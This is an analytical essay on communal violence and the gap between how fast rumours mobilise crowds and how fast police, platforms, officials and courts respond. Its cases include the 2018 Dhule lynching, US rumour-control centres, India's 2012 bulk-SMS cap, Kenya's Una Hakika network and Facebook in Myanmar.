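# Communal incitement, generative AI and the speed of emergency response

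## What the speed mismatch is and how to measure it

Communal violence is violence against people because of the religious, ethnic or national group to which their attackers think they belong. Rumours have long preceded it, and since the 2010s many have spread by phone as forwarded messages, posts and videos, which can bring a crowd into the street within hours. The institutions that might stop the crowd take anything from minutes to years to act. Platforms review and remove material, police send officers, officials publish corrections and courts pass sentence. The speed mismatch is the difference between how fast the crowd acts and how fast these institutions respond.

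On 1 July 2018 a mob in Rainpada, a village in the western Indian state of Maharashtra, beat five men to death. The men came from a nomadic community that lives by begging, and one of them had spoken to a young girl. For weeks WhatsApp messages in the district had warned of gangs who stole children for their organs. Vishwas Gangurde, a mason, told Scroll.in, an Indian news site, that he saw villagers chasing the men at about 9.30 in the morning. He said he and another man got them into the village council office and locked the door, and he then rang the police. The mob broke in an hour before the police arrived. The head of the state police did not publicly ask people to disbelieve the rumours until the next day, according to the fact-checking site BOOM's *Dhule Lynching Takes Death Toll Due To Fake News To 23* (2018). On the day itself, the violence came before any institution acted, but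 the district's police superintendent said his force had spent the previous month and a half sending out WhatsApp messages and newspaper notices saying that no such gangs existed.

### The terms

A rumour is an unverified claim that passes from person to person, whether it proves true or false. In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, the psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) identify rumours by the weak evidence behind them. In the week after the bombing of Hiroshima, people spread a false rumour that the Allies had destroyed the city with a mist of petrol and a true one that the bomb drew its energy from splitting small particles. DiFonzo and Bordia add that people use rumours to make sense of a threat and to manage it, which helps to explain why rumours spread quickly. A parent who hears about kidnappers loses little by forwarding the warning, but may fear losing a child by stopping to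 check.

Misinformation is false information that people spread without knowing it is false. Disinformation is false information that someone creates or spreads to deceive. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises the British communications regulator Ofcom, points out that disinformation easily becomes misinformation when someone believes a lie and repeats it. A crowd acts on what it believes, so the difference hardly matters on the day, though it matters later in court. Either label also requires somebody to have shown that the claim is false, which takes time, and until then a police officer or moderator is dealing with a rumour.

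Incitement means words or images that urge others to violence or hatred. The legal threshold differs by country. Some states make it an offence to incite racial hatred but not religious hatred, and some leave the matter to civil law. The closest thing to a common standard is the Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in 2012 and the UN human rights office published in its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). It sets out six factors for deciding whether a state may treat speech as a crime: the context, the speaker's standing, the intent, the content and form, the extent of circulation, and the likelihood of harm, including how imminent it is. Speech can be criminal under this test even if no violence follows. The test does require intent, and recklessness is not enough, so people who forwarded the kidnapping messages because they believed them would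 probably fall outside it. The test suits a court with plenty of time, but a moderator who has ten minutes to judge one video knows little about any factor other than its content.

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. According to *generative artificial intelligence*, a glossary entry by the US standards agency NIST, the models imitate the structure of the data they take in to generate new, synthetic content. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a report for the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, gives the example of an image from February 2025 that showed masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital. It drew more than 1.7 million views, although no such incident had happened.

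Rainpada is a borderline case of communal violence. The mob attacked the five men because it took them for kidnappers, and nobody reported a slogan against their community. But farmers nearby told Scroll.in of their open resentment of the begging nomads, and people more easily mistake strangers for criminals when they belong to a despised group.

### Eight clocks

Comparing cases requires the same times from each one. Who holds the record of each time matters almost as much as the time itself.

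| Clock | What it marks | Who usually holds the time |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that starts the case, or the first circulation of the rumour where there was no event | Witnesses, police |
| First false claim | The earliest message that invents an event or gets a real one wrong | Anyone, if the post is public; often nobody, if the message is private |
| First call to gather | The earliest message that asks people to come to a place | Members of the chat group or channel |
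| First violence | The first attack on a person, home, business or place of worship | Witnesses, police, phone footage |
| Police deployment | Officers on the spot, as opposed to the order to send them | Police |
| Official correction | The first public statement by an authority that contradicts the claim | The authority |
| Platform action | The first removal, label or limit on the material | The platform |
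| First court decision | The first conviction or binding order | The court |

The escalation window is the time from the trigger to the first violence. For each institution, response latency is the time from the trigger to its first effective act. An act is effective if it reaches the people or the place it was meant for, such as when a post disappears from view or officers are in the street, whether or not it calms anyone. If "effective" meant "stopped the violence", every effective response would be in time by definition.

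A response can prevent violence only if its latency is shorter than the window. At Rainpada the beating began soon after a man spoke to a child, so no police force 20 kilometres away could have prevented the first blow. But by Gangurde's account, the mob took most of an hour after his call to break down the door, and the police came an hour after that, nearly two hours after he called. Enough officers arriving before the door broke would have found the five men behind it alive. About twelve hours later, in the town of Malegaon in the next district, a crowd attacked a family of five over the same rumour. *Fake news turns deadly in India* (MPR News, 2018) reports that a resident pulled them into his house while the mob stoned his windows, and that the police got them out alive.

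Responding within the window does not guarantee that police will prevent violence. In Dhule, the window lasted for weeks at least if it is counted from when the rumour first circulated rather than from the conversation with the girl. Police sent counter-messages well within that time, and the killings still happened. Early arrival also does not help if the officers do not want to stop the crowd.

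### The arithmetic of delay

The doubling time of a message, d, is the number of hours it takes for the number of people who have seen it to double. If N people have seen it now, N × 2^(L/d) people will have seen it after a delay of L hours.

If a message's audience doubles every two hours (d = 2) and an institution takes six hours to act (L = 6), the audience doubles three times before anyone acts, growing by a factor of 2^3 = 8, from 1,000 people to 8,000. If the doubling time falls to one hour, the audience doubles six times in the same delay and grows by a factor of 2^6 = 64, to 64,000. To bring the factor back to 8, the institution would have to act within three hours. The factor depends only on the ratio of L to d, so halving the doubling time squares the factor unless the institution also halves its delay.

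These figures are illustrative, but the two-hour doubling time has some basis in data. *Toward Early and Order-of-Magnitude Cascade Prediction in Social Networks* (2016) contains data on chains of reposts on a microblogging network in 2011. The ones that went viral took about 18 hours on average to reach 500 accounts. Going from one account to 500 takes about nine doublings, or one every two hours at a steady pace. Real growth is not steady, and the figure is old and comes only from messages that went viral.

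Real spread also levels off. *To Go Viral* (2014) applies the mathematics of epidemics to popular YouTube videos and shows early growth close to exponential, but a message eventually runs out of people who have not seen it or who still care. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) found that Facebook posts from around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 collected 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. Facebook began to remove older posts nearly a week after the attack, and those removals disrupted less than 1% of predicted engagement.

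So the formula overstates the harm done by late hours of delay, and a simulation gives some idea by how much. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) let illegal posts spread through a model network of about 10,000 accounts and varied how quickly the platform removed them. Removal cut the number of people who saw the posts by 95–100% when the average delay was under nine hours, but by only about 60% when it was a day. The share of the audience that removal failed to protect thus rose from about 5% to about 40%, or eightfold, in fifteen hours. The formula with d = 2 would have given a factor of about 180. The simulation may understate the harm of delay, because it assumes that illegal posts are no more appealing than others, and a story about stolen children may well be more appealing.

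Reach does not measure violence either. Of the AI-generated items that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined, 22 had a million views or more, and more than half of those had little or no potential to cause a specific harm. They note that a consumer boycott needs tens of thousands of believers, while an attack may need only one. Cutting a rumour's audience to an eighth does not cut the risk of a riot to an eighth, and nobody knows how the two are related.

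### Where the measurements fail

Platforms seldom publish when they acted on a particular post. The European Union comes closest to requiring it. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms file a record of each moderation decision in a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these records, which eight platforms had filed for the second half of 2025. Nobody can match the records to particular posts, so the database cannot show when a platform took down a video that brought a crowd out. Some of the data are also missing or doubtful. Facebook and Instagram filed nothing for two days at the end of July 2025. X reported zero delay on its decisions while also reporting that humans made every one of them, and *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) treats this combination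 as a reason to doubt X's figures.

Platforms' own reports measure delays from when someone notifies them, and most reported a median of under 24 hours in 2024. Truong and colleagues measured from the time of posting and estimated average delays of about 6 days on TikTok and 31 days on Facebook for material that the platforms classed as illegal. They think most of the gap arises before anyone notices the post. Response latency runs from the trigger, so a platform's published figure will nearly always understate it.

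Private messages leave no public record, and the first false claim in the Rainpada case has no known date. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message. A day after the killings, the police team tracing the kidnapping messages had no leads. A taxi driver in Dhule city told Scroll.in that one of the videos had been circulating in his groups for more than a year. A farmer near Rainpada said that only educated young people there used WhatsApp, and that the story had come by word of mouth and from television.

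The police supplied their own response time for the Dhule lynching and had an obvious interest in a short interval. The Quint's *Dhule lynching mob wanted bodies to burnt on the spot* reports that an officer from the local station said the distress call came at about 11 and his men arrived at about noon, when all five victims were already dead. Gangurde put the delay at nearly two hours and said the men were still alive when the police came. He was not neutral either, since the crowd had hit him and he blamed the police for coming late with five or six men. The Wire's *In another rumour triggered lynching five men killed in Maharashtra* reports that the police said the victims reached the village at 11, an hour and a half after Gangurde says he saw the chase. The two reports also disagree on the distance to the station, which is 20 kilometres in one and 40 in the other. BloombergQuint's *23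 Arrested for Lynching 5 Persons Over WhatsApp Rumour in Dhule* reported that the state's chief minister declared the next day that the police had "acted swiftly". Without a call log, the response time can only be placed somewhere between one hour and two.

The choice of cases is another problem. BOOM counted 18 fatal attacks over child-kidnapping rumours in India in the first half of 2018, with 23 deaths. It compiled the list from news reports and calls to district police because no official figures existed. A list of fatal attacks leaves out the places where the same rumour arrived and nothing happened, and there were surely a great many. In the microblog data from 2011, 208 of 2.1 million chains of reposts went viral, or about one in ten thousand.

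Selecting cases by their outcome distorts the measured times in a predictable direction. A quick response that prevents a riot leaves no case to study, so in any collection of riots the response will look late or feeble, whether or not speed makes a difference in general. Such a collection also cannot be used to estimate the probability that a given rumour ends in violence, which is what a police commander with many rumours and few officers would most like to know.

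It helps to start from claims instead of riots, as Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues did with 112 items that Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. All the items were made or altered with AI, or suspected to be. The researchers judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm, and that two could trigger unrest or violence or serve to justify it. Two in 112 is not the rate at which AI content causes unrest, because fact-checkers pick claims that look worth checking and the researchers were judging potential harm, not recording actual harm. The researchers also insist that a trigger is only one part of the cause, since the tensions behind a riot build up over years.

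Another useful comparison is with Solapur, 250 kilometres away by bus, where the five victims at Rainpada came from. The head of their village council told Scroll.in that the kidnapping rumours had gone viral there too, but that no such attack had followed.

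## Rumours, riots and rumour-control centres, 1967 to 2013

American officials tried to outpace rumours by telephone half a century before the killings at Rainpada. In the summer of 1967 riots broke out in more than a hundred American cities, and President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission, led by Governor Otto Kerner of Illinois, to explain them. The commission reported in 1968 that rumours had "significantly aggravated tension and disorder" in more than 65 per cent of the disorders it studied.

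CityLab (2015) reported that rumours "helped incite" 65 per cent of the riots, but the Kerner Commission's claim was narrower. Webb's *Rumor Control During Civil Disorders* (1969), a guide for city managers, gives the full passage. In Tampa and New Haven, the commission wrote, a rumour turned an incident into a riot. In Detroit and Newark, rumours made the work of police and community leaders much harder, even where they did not start the violence. The commission looked closely at only 24 disorders, so 65 per cent means about sixteen of them, and it had no matching count of rumours in cities that stayed calm. It also rejected the idea that a single incident caused a riot, finding that tension built up through a series of incidents over weeks or months and that violence usually began almost at once after the last of them.

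In Tampa the last incident before the unrest was real. A white policeman shot dead a black teenager, Martin Chambers. Early in the unrest a deputy sheriff died, and the news agencies sent out a news flash that rioters had killed him. Reporters established within 30 minutes that he had died of a heart attack, but according to Webb the city was already in turmoil by then.

Troops took far longer to arrive in Detroit. Pimentel (2020) gives the times in *Det(riot)ers*. Police raided an illegal bar at about 3.30 in the morning on 23 July 1967, and onlookers were throwing bottles before the last police cars left at 4.40. The city called in the National Guard by 5.25 that afternoon. The governor asked for federal troops at 10.46 the next morning, and paratroopers entered the city some fifteen hours later, at about two in the morning on 25 July. The first of them had been at a nearby airfield for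 twelve of those hours. The delay was mostly political. President Johnson suspected that the governor, a Republican, wanted him to take the blame, and the attorney general did not know the law on federal intervention. It is also unclear whether earlier deployment would have saved lives, since law enforcement personnel killed 30 of the 43 people who died.

### The rumour-control centres

Chicago's Commission on Human Relations opened Rumor Central in 1967, and other cities copied it. Residents who had heard something alarming rang a number advertised in newspapers and on television. The operator looked at a blackboard and a wall map that showed every confirmed incident. If neither showed the reported incident, the operator passed a written slip to a colleague whose only job was to verify reports.

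The checkers rang the police at least every 20 minutes, and one of their staff sat in police headquarters listening to reports as they came in. Others drove to the scene and phoned back. Staff also used a telephone directory in street order to ring people at random on the block in question and ask whether they saw any trouble. New facts reached every operator within two or three minutes, and the centre called back anyone whose question it could not answer at first. Webb advised cities to keep the line separate from the police number, because callers, especially black callers, suspected the police of slanting the facts.

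Rumor Central's first serious test came in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King. It had two lines open, and thousands of people rang. It added three lines and eventually had ten, with fifteen people answering day and night. Staff checked rumours quickly, but for a time callers waited hours because the switchboard could not keep up.

Many of the rumours callers repeated were predictions, which could not be checked however quickly staff worked. Detroit's centre gave its staff a standard answer for such calls, that nothing supported the story and riots were not inevitable. Terry Ann Knopf, then a researcher at Brandeis University, told Webb that these vague predictions normally came first and kept tension high, and that specific stories followed and set off action. Webb also praised the mayor of New York for spreading false word that his city was quiet, and thought this might be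 the most effective technique of all. His evidence was the opinion of unnamed observers. Rumor Central's supervisor, by contrast, believed that only the truth, good or bad, would work.

Knopf counted at least 97 centres and was sceptical of them in *Rumors, Race and Riots* (1975). She found that rumours and riots occurred together, but she later told CityLab that rumours were "a symptom of all the underlying causes". Most callers were frightened white people in the suburbs, some way from any violence. Black residents asked neighbours and relatives, and had little reason to trust a service with ties to the police. Most centres closed in the early 1970s. Baltimore's survived for decades, and in 1998 an employee said it received about a dozen calls a day, half of them from people asking what the service was.

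KUOW's *Seattle officials feared these rumors would start race riots* (2018) quotes July 1968 entries from the logs of Seattle's centre. One caller reported seeing "a group of black people" in a suburb, and another had heard that black men planned to rape all the white women in the area. Time reported that a supposed armed gang on a street corner was a junior baseball team waiting for a bus with its bats. KUOW adds that Seattle had no riot in those decades. It is impossible to tell whether the centre contributed to that, and the people it calmed were not the ones likely to riot.

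Two black activists, Celes King and Luther Fuller, founded a different kind of centre in Los Angeles in 1968, without the city government. Its volunteers went to crime scenes and protests to see for themselves what was happening. King thought the centre was remarkably effective because black residents who did not believe the white press would believe people they knew. As a founder he was not a neutral judge, but his explanation is plausible.

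### The interval before a riot

A correction needs time to work. The political scientist Donald Horowitz gives the most thorough account of that interval in *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001). He examined about 150 riots in some fifty countries, mainly in Asia, Africa and the former Soviet Union, along with fifty control cases to guard against the bias of studying only riots.

Horowitz describes a recurring sequence. An event such as a killing, a procession or an election result angers one group, and a mass attack follows, often after a lull of a few hours or several days. During the lull people talk, gather and arm themselves, and rumours multiply.

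The rumours tend to accuse the future victims of having done, or of being about to do, what the crowd itself is about to do. In Sri Lanka people heard that a Tamil army was marching south, and in northern Nigeria that an Ibo army was marching north. Neither army existed. Horowitz argues that such stories turn an attack into self-defence in the minds of the attackers, and that they strengthen whoever in the crowd proposes the most extreme action. On this account, rumours give people permission to attack as well as misinforming them, and people who want permission may not welcome a correction. Someone who refutes one story in the lull may find another in its place an hour later.

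He also found that rioters choose their targets precisely and avoid danger to themselves. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) lists four conditions that make an ethnic riot most likely: antagonism between the groups, an emotional reaction to an event, a belief that killing is justified, and a judgement that the police are unlikely to respond. Officers who arrive early stop the people in front of them and also weaken the fourth condition, because everyone else then expects the police to respond.

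### The case that speed is not the bottleneck

Horowitz gave deliberate organisation a limited role. Paul Brass, a political scientist who studied the north Indian city of Aligarh over several decades, thought this excused the organisers. In *The Production of Hindu-Muslim Violence in Contemporary India* (2003), he argued that towns with repeated riots have an "institutionalised riot system", a loose network of people with known roles. Some keep old grievances alive between riots. Others, whom he called "conversion specialists", decide when a quarrel over a kite or a girl should become a battle between communities. They also bring in the crowd and spread the rumours.

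If Brass is right, the lull is partly a time when people who could turn an incident into a riot decide whether to do so. Possible triggers happen all the time, and most come to nothing because none of these people wants a riot just then. A rumour-control centre in such a town would be responding to the people who make up the rumours. It is uncertain how far Brass's account applies beyond towns like Aligarh. His account rests on close observation of a few places, and the existence of a network that becomes visible only when a riot happens is hard to disprove. Bhavnani, Findley and Kuklinski (2009), in *Rumor dynamics in ethnic violence*, ran a computer simulation whose results fall somewhere between the two positions. Rumours that promote violence spread in their model without any leaders, but survived best when leaders held extreme beliefs.

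Steven Wilkinson's *Votes and Violence* (2004) shifted attention from the organisers of riots to the police. It used a record of Hindu-Muslim riots from 1950 to 1995 that he and Ashutosh Varshney had compiled from reports in the *Times of India*. State governments command the police in India, and Wilkinson argued that even a poorly equipped force can stop a riot if the politicians in charge clearly order it to. He therefore asked when state governments give that order.

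Wilkinson argues that state governments in India prevent riots when they need minority votes. A government may need these votes because its own supporters include many Muslims, or because so many parties compete that it could soon want a partner with Muslim supporters. Wilkinson measured competition by the effective number of parties, a count that weights each party by its share of the vote. States where the number was above about 3.5 had markedly fewer riots. In states with two or three main parties, the outcome depended on whether the governing party drew on Muslim votes. Competition within towns created the opposite incentive. In Uttar Pradesh, riots were more likely in towns with close elections, where a party could gain by getting Hindus to vote as Hindus.

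Bihar and Gujarat show the pattern. In Bihar, one of the poorest and worst-policed states, riots fell sharply after 1990 under a chief minister, Lalu Prasad Yadav, who depended on Muslim voters and told officials he would hold them responsible for any violence. In Gujarat, riots in 2002 killed more than a thousand people, most of them Muslims, after a fire on a train killed 59 Hindus. Gujarat had a stronger administration and about a day's warning, but it had two main parties, and the governing one did not rely on Muslim votes.

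This argument leads to different predictions from one based on speed. If it is correct, riots would fall when a government that needs minority votes replaces one that does not, even if rumours travel as fast as before and the police have the same vehicles, as happened in Bihar. Riots would also cluster before elections and in marginal seats, and where the government is indifferent, killing would continue after the police arrived. If speed were the main constraint, faster communication would bring more riots everywhere, and faster policing would prevent them under any government.

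The evidence for Wilkinson's theory has limits. A national newspaper misses small riots, and a government that wants minority votes may differ from its rivals in other ways. The theory also explains less about a killing like the one at Rainpada, where the mob needed no political sponsor and an order from the state capital could not have arrived in time. For large riots, though, it is hard to dismiss. Getting police there sooner does not help if they have no orders to act, so response speed matters most where the authorities are already willing to act.

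### The message cap of August 2012

In August 2012, India's government banned bulk text messages to counter a panic. Riots between Bodos and Muslims in the north-eastern state of Assam had displaced large numbers of people in July, and Muslim organisations had held protest rallies in several cities. Then a rumour spread that Muslims would take revenge on north-easterners living in the south and west of the country once the fasting month of Ramzan ended on 20 August. *India Bans Mass SMS to Counter Panic* (Shah, 2012) describes students and workers rushing to the railway station in Bengaluru (then usually called Bangalore) on 15 and 16 August after a hoax text message. Muralidharan wrote for Index on Censorship that by the second day people were also leaving Pune, Hyderabad and Chennai, despite officials' efforts to reassure them. Tens of thousands fled, according to Dawn's *India withdraws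 ban on bulk text messages* (2012).

On 17 August the government ordered every telephone company in India to block bulk messages, which it defined as more than five. It also blocked multimedia messages with attachments over 25 kilobytes, which ruled out nearly all video. Banks and railways were exempt. The limit rose to twenty on 23 August and ended on 30 August, according to a minister's answer in parliament, the Lok Sabha's *Ban on Bulk SMS and MMS* (2012). The cap applied to prepaid accounts, which made up 97 per cent of the market according to Mallet and Crabtree (2012). The government separately blocked 245 web pages.

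The cap of five messages a day was a form of friction, a design that slows sharing for everyone without judging the content. WhatsApp later limited forwarding on the same principle. The cap came two days after the first mass departures, and a rumour could still spread quickly under it. If everyone who received a warning used the day's allowance to forward it to five new people, the seventh round would reach 5^7, or 78,125 people, and the rounds could follow one another within minutes. The cap restrained only people who would have sent more than five messages, so it worked against mass senders but hardly affected a worried student warning four friends. People could also still pass on the rumour by telephone.

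Nobody has shown that the restrictions on text messages worked. *Silencing SMS* (Parthasarathi and Amanullah, 2012) could not establish whether they had stemmed the rumours or the violence. It notes that newspapers in the south reported the threats on 16 August and that text messages then amplified those reports, but the government curbed only the texts. Parthasarathi and Amanullah also kept receiving advertisements by text throughout. The panic subsided that month, but the date on which the attacks were supposed to begin also passed without them, which would have ended the rumour anyway. The harm caused by the restrictions is better documented. People across the country could not send their usual Eid greetings, and operators' revenues fell by seven or eight per cent.

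### Una Hakika

That same month in Kenya, on 22 August 2012, Pokomo attackers killed 52 people in the Orma village of Riketa, in the Tana Delta, where Pokomo farmers and Orma herders compete for land and water. Three more rounds of killing followed before the government deployed security forces on 13 September, 22 days after the first attack. By then 105 people were dead. Violence resumed in December and January, bringing the death toll to an estimated 170.

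The Sentinel Project, a Canadian charity that works to prevent mass atrocities, sent a team there in early 2013. The team found that people heard national news on the radio but almost nothing reliable about the next village, which might belong to the other group. In October 2013 the charity started a project called Una Hakika, Swahili for "are you sure?", with a Kenyan partner, iHub Research. The main account is the project's final report, *Una Hakika* (2015), by Boyd, Green and colleagues.

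Anyone who heard a rumour could report it by text message, phone call, email or website, or through one of 200 trained volunteers. Staff entered it in a database, used further reports of the same rumour to track how far it had spread, and ranked it by how likely it was to lead to violence. They then tried to check it with more than one source, drawing on the police, the Red Cross, other organisations or nearby residents. They normally replied through the channel used to report it, and for the most inflammatory rumours they also called on elders or religious leaders.

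Una Hakika differed from the American centres in two ways. It sent its answer only to places that had already reported the rumour. If people in one village wrongly believed that a second had been attacked, the staff did not tell a third village that had heard nothing, because some people there might remember the story and forget the denial. Also, when an inflammatory rumour proved true, staff sometimes delayed the reply briefly so that tempers could cool and they could consult local leaders on the wording.

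Prabhakar (2019) interviewed the project's staff for *Learning from Una Hakika* and reported that they verified some rumours in minutes and others in days. People who reported a rumour got an estimate of when to expect a reply. The project published no median response time, although its purpose was to provide timely information.

It did publish the course of one rumour. A Pokomo fisherman disappeared on the evening of 30 July 2015, and people feared murder. The first report came from the village of Nduru, and reports had come from four places by the second day, eight by the third, nine by the fourth and ten by the fifth. The number roughly doubled each day and then levelled off, much slower than the two-hour doubling on the microblog network. Kipao, an Orma village, reported the rumour a day later than its Pokomo neighbour Ngao because the two villages barely spoke to each other. First Draft's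 *How Una Hakika helped slow the spread of dangerous rumors in rural Kenya* adds that the rumour was true, and that searchers found the body, with machete wounds, three days after the first report. By the fifth day the local government was using the network to give out the facts and appeal for calm.

Una Hakika's speed was clearer in July 2014, when gunmen attacked the police station at Gamba and killed eleven people. Residents told Una Hakika about the attack several hours before they told the authorities, and its staff passed on the alarm. Residents' trust in the service also had a drawback, because some villagers made up reports to get police posted near them or near their rivals. In March 2015 a story about bombs around Ngao led to a new police camp there, and people in Kipao then complained that the government was siding with Ngao.

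The project measured its effect by surveying the same twelve villages in January 2014 and September 2015. Residents said that news of neighbouring villages and the county now reached them three to four days sooner. The share who tried to check doubtful information rose by 6.8 per cent, a modest gain, though the project's director described it to First Draft as dramatic. About one in ten named Una Hakika as the source they trusted most, behind only radio and television. Fewer than 28 per cent of subscribers replied to a separate text-message poll. Those who did scored Una Hakika about 8 out of 10, with the lowest mark for neutrality.

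None of this shows that the network prevented violence. There were no comparison villages, and in some places chiefs called a meeting and the survey team interviewed whoever volunteered. Boyd and colleagues warn readers not to infer causes from the changes. Killings between the two groups did fall steeply, but the security forces had moved in and the election of March 2013 had passed before the network existed. Knowing about a danger did not always help either. In November 2014 the staff marked the area around Hurara as high risk, and the following summer several people died there when farmers and herders fought over land. The Sentinel Project later used the same method in the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Sudan, where it enrolled more than 27,000 subscribers. In 2024 one of its funders, CHIC, in *Learnings from the Sentinel Project*, still listed robust evaluation of impact among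 the things the field needed to develop.

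## Facebook and the violence in Myanmar, 2014 to 2018

Una Hakika's staff could check a rumour by ringing someone they knew in the next village, but Facebook had no staff in Myanmar, a mostly Buddhist country of some 50 million people that came online within a few years of emerging from military rule. In 2012 only 1.1 per cent of its people used the internet. Stecklow (2018) reports in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation, that Facebook had 18 million users there by 2018, about a third of the population. Many of them used no other site.

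The events that followed involved two different problems, though they are often told as a single story. A riot in the city of Mandalay in 2014 and a panic in September 2017 each developed over days, so a quicker response could have made a difference. The army's campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, lasted years, and removing individual posts more quickly would have done little against it.

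### Mandalay, July 2014

A Buddhist woman told police in Mandalay that the two Muslim brothers who owned the teashop where she worked had raped her. The accusation was false. A local website published it, and it went viral after a monk named Wirathu posted it on his Facebook page, according to Al Jazeera's *Rape used as a weapon in Myanmar to ignite fear* (2015). Wirathu led a movement that portrayed Muslims as a threat to the Buddhist majority, and he had more than 30,000 friends and followers on Facebook.

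The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news magazine, dates his first posts about the brothers to late June. On 1 July he wrote that he had tried to contact them and demanded that they answer publicly for the crime. He then shared an entry with their names, telephone numbers and addresses, and many others shared it too. Several hours later a crowd gathered at the teashop, and Buddhists and Muslims fought.

On Wednesday 2 July the main opposition party, the National League for Democracy, warned the public about online rumours. Its spokesman told Radio Free Asia (*Anti-muslim riots turn deadly in Myanmar's Mandalay city*) that the authorities had a duty to investigate the rape report and tell people how the inquiry was going. Instead, a senior police officer told Reuters that rape charges had been filed. The statement was probably accurate, and it must have made the rumour more believable.

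That evening hundreds of people surrounded the teashop. Police fired rubber bullets and tried, with little success, to confine the rioters to parts of the city, according to *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* (McLaughlin, 2018). Men on motorcycles shouted anti-Muslim slogans and threw bricks at Muslim homes. The riots killed one Buddhist and one Muslim.

The president's office wanted Facebook to act but had no contact at the company. An official named Zaw Htay turned to Chris Tun, who ran the consultancy Deloitte's business in Myanmar. Tun tried into the night to reach Facebook officials in the United States but failed, perhaps partly because 9 p.m. in Mandalay is 7:30 a.m. in California. He fell asleep, and the president's office then blocked Facebook in the city. When Tun woke, he had five or six emails from Facebook officials worried that people could not reach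 the site.

Nobody recorded the hour of Wirathu's first post, so the times below are measured from the 1 July post that included the brothers' addresses. Each would be several days longer if counted from late June, when the rumour first circulated. The accounts also disagree by a day. The French news agency AFP says the riots flared on 1 July, while McLaughlin puts the crowd at the teashop on the evening of 2 July.

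| Actor | Act | Time after the post of 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | First violence | Several hours |
| Police | Officers at the teashop, unable to disperse the crowd | Several hours |
| Opposition party | Warning about rumours | About a day |
| Government | Block on Facebook in Mandalay | One to two days |
| Government | Curfew | About two days |
| State media | Report that the accusation was false | 19 days |
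| Courts | Sentences of 21 years for five people who started the rumour | Months |
| Facebook | Removal of the post | None known |

State media corrected the claim on 20 July, reporting that the woman had taken money to accuse the brothers, according to The Financial Express' *False rape claim behind latest religious clashes in Myanmar* (2014). The riots had ended two weeks earlier.

Zaw Htay later said that blocking Facebook had stopped the clashes. The police chief, Win Kaung, also called it necessary, according to The Diplomat's *The Meaning of the Mandalay Riots in Myanmar* (2014). Neither was a neutral judge. The block coincided with the curfew and with a police operation that led to 362 arrests, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the police. It also did not stop thousands of people, some carrying sticks, from coming out on 4 July for the funeral of one of the dead.

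Some observers doubted that the riot was spontaneous. Human Rights Watch (2014) noted that a rape case against one of Wirathu's supporters had drawn demonstrators to a Mandalay courthouse that same week, and suggested that someone might have planned the attacks in advance. A fake memo also circulated on Facebook, claiming that the opposition meant to use the riots to protect Muslims. Justice Trust, an American rights group, accused hard-liners in the government of using organised gangs of armed men who posed as a spontaneous mob (Lipes, 2015). This accusation is hard to confirm, but if the woman's confession was true, somebody paid for the rumour, and Wirathu resembles the "conversion specialists" whom Brass described in Aligarh.

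Even so, the post with the addresses was easier to moderate than most rumours, because giving an angry public the home addresses of two accused men is dangerous whether or not the rape accusation is true. A reviewer who could read the post could have removed it in minutes, and there were several hours in which to do so. Removal might not have stopped men who already knew where the teashop was, but it would have kept the address from many others.

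### The chain messages of September 2017

On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked police and army posts in Rakhine, and the army began what it called clearance operations. About two weeks later two chain letters spread across the rest of the country on Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. One warned Buddhists that Muslims would attack on 11 September, and the other warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhist nationalists on the same day. Each group read that the other was about to do what its own members feared most, and Horowitz found much the same in the rumours before other riots.

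Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the news site Vox in April 2018 that he had received a call about the episode on a Saturday morning and that the company's systems had detected the messages and stopped them. Six Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) replied in an open letter on 5 April: "We believe your system, in this case, was us." They had found the messages, which had already been circulating for three days when they emailed Facebook on Saturday 9 September. Messenger had no reporting function in Myanmar, so people who received the messages could not alert the company. Many said they did not know the sender, a pattern that Facebook's software could have detected.

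Facebook acted between three and six days after the messages began to spread, and was unaware of the problem for at least the first three. BusinessLIVE's *Myanmar activists get Mark Zuckerberg's attention in fight against Facebook hate speech* (2018) reports that Facebook took three days to act even after the groups had reported the messages. On that account, it acted on about 12 September, six days after the messages began to spread and a day after the supposed attacks. If the three days instead cover the time before the email, Facebook acted on the day it heard.

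The groups said the letters had paralysed major cities, caused widespread fear and set off at least three violent incidents. It is unclear whether Facebook's action prevented any others. At the time Messenger did not use end-to-end encryption for ordinary chats, so Facebook could find and stop other copies of a letter once it had one, but how quickly it could act depended on somebody handing over that first copy.

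In October 2018 Paul Mozur of the *New York Times*, citing two people, reported that military intelligence had spread both warning letters through accounts that posed as news sites and celebrity fan pages. If that is right, the state body best placed to calm the panic had caused it, and an official correction was unlikely.

Zuckerberg answered the letter within days. *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here's His Apology* (Roose and Mozur, 2018) reproduces his email, in which he apologised for not making the groups' role clear and said that Facebook had added dozens of Burmese-speaking reviewers and was making conversations in Messenger easier to report. The groups were not satisfied and asked what Facebook had done about duplicate posts, a problem they had described to it in December 2017. They also said that people who repeatedly broke the rules were still on the platform.

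### Why Facebook was slow

Someone had to read a Burmese post before Facebook could judge it, and for years the company had almost nobody who could.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers |
|---|---|
| 2014 | One, a contractor in Dublin |
| 2015 | A second from early in the year, and two hired in Manila by an outside contractor |
| June 2018 | About 60 at the contractor's operation in Kuala Lumpur |
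| Late 2018 | 99 |

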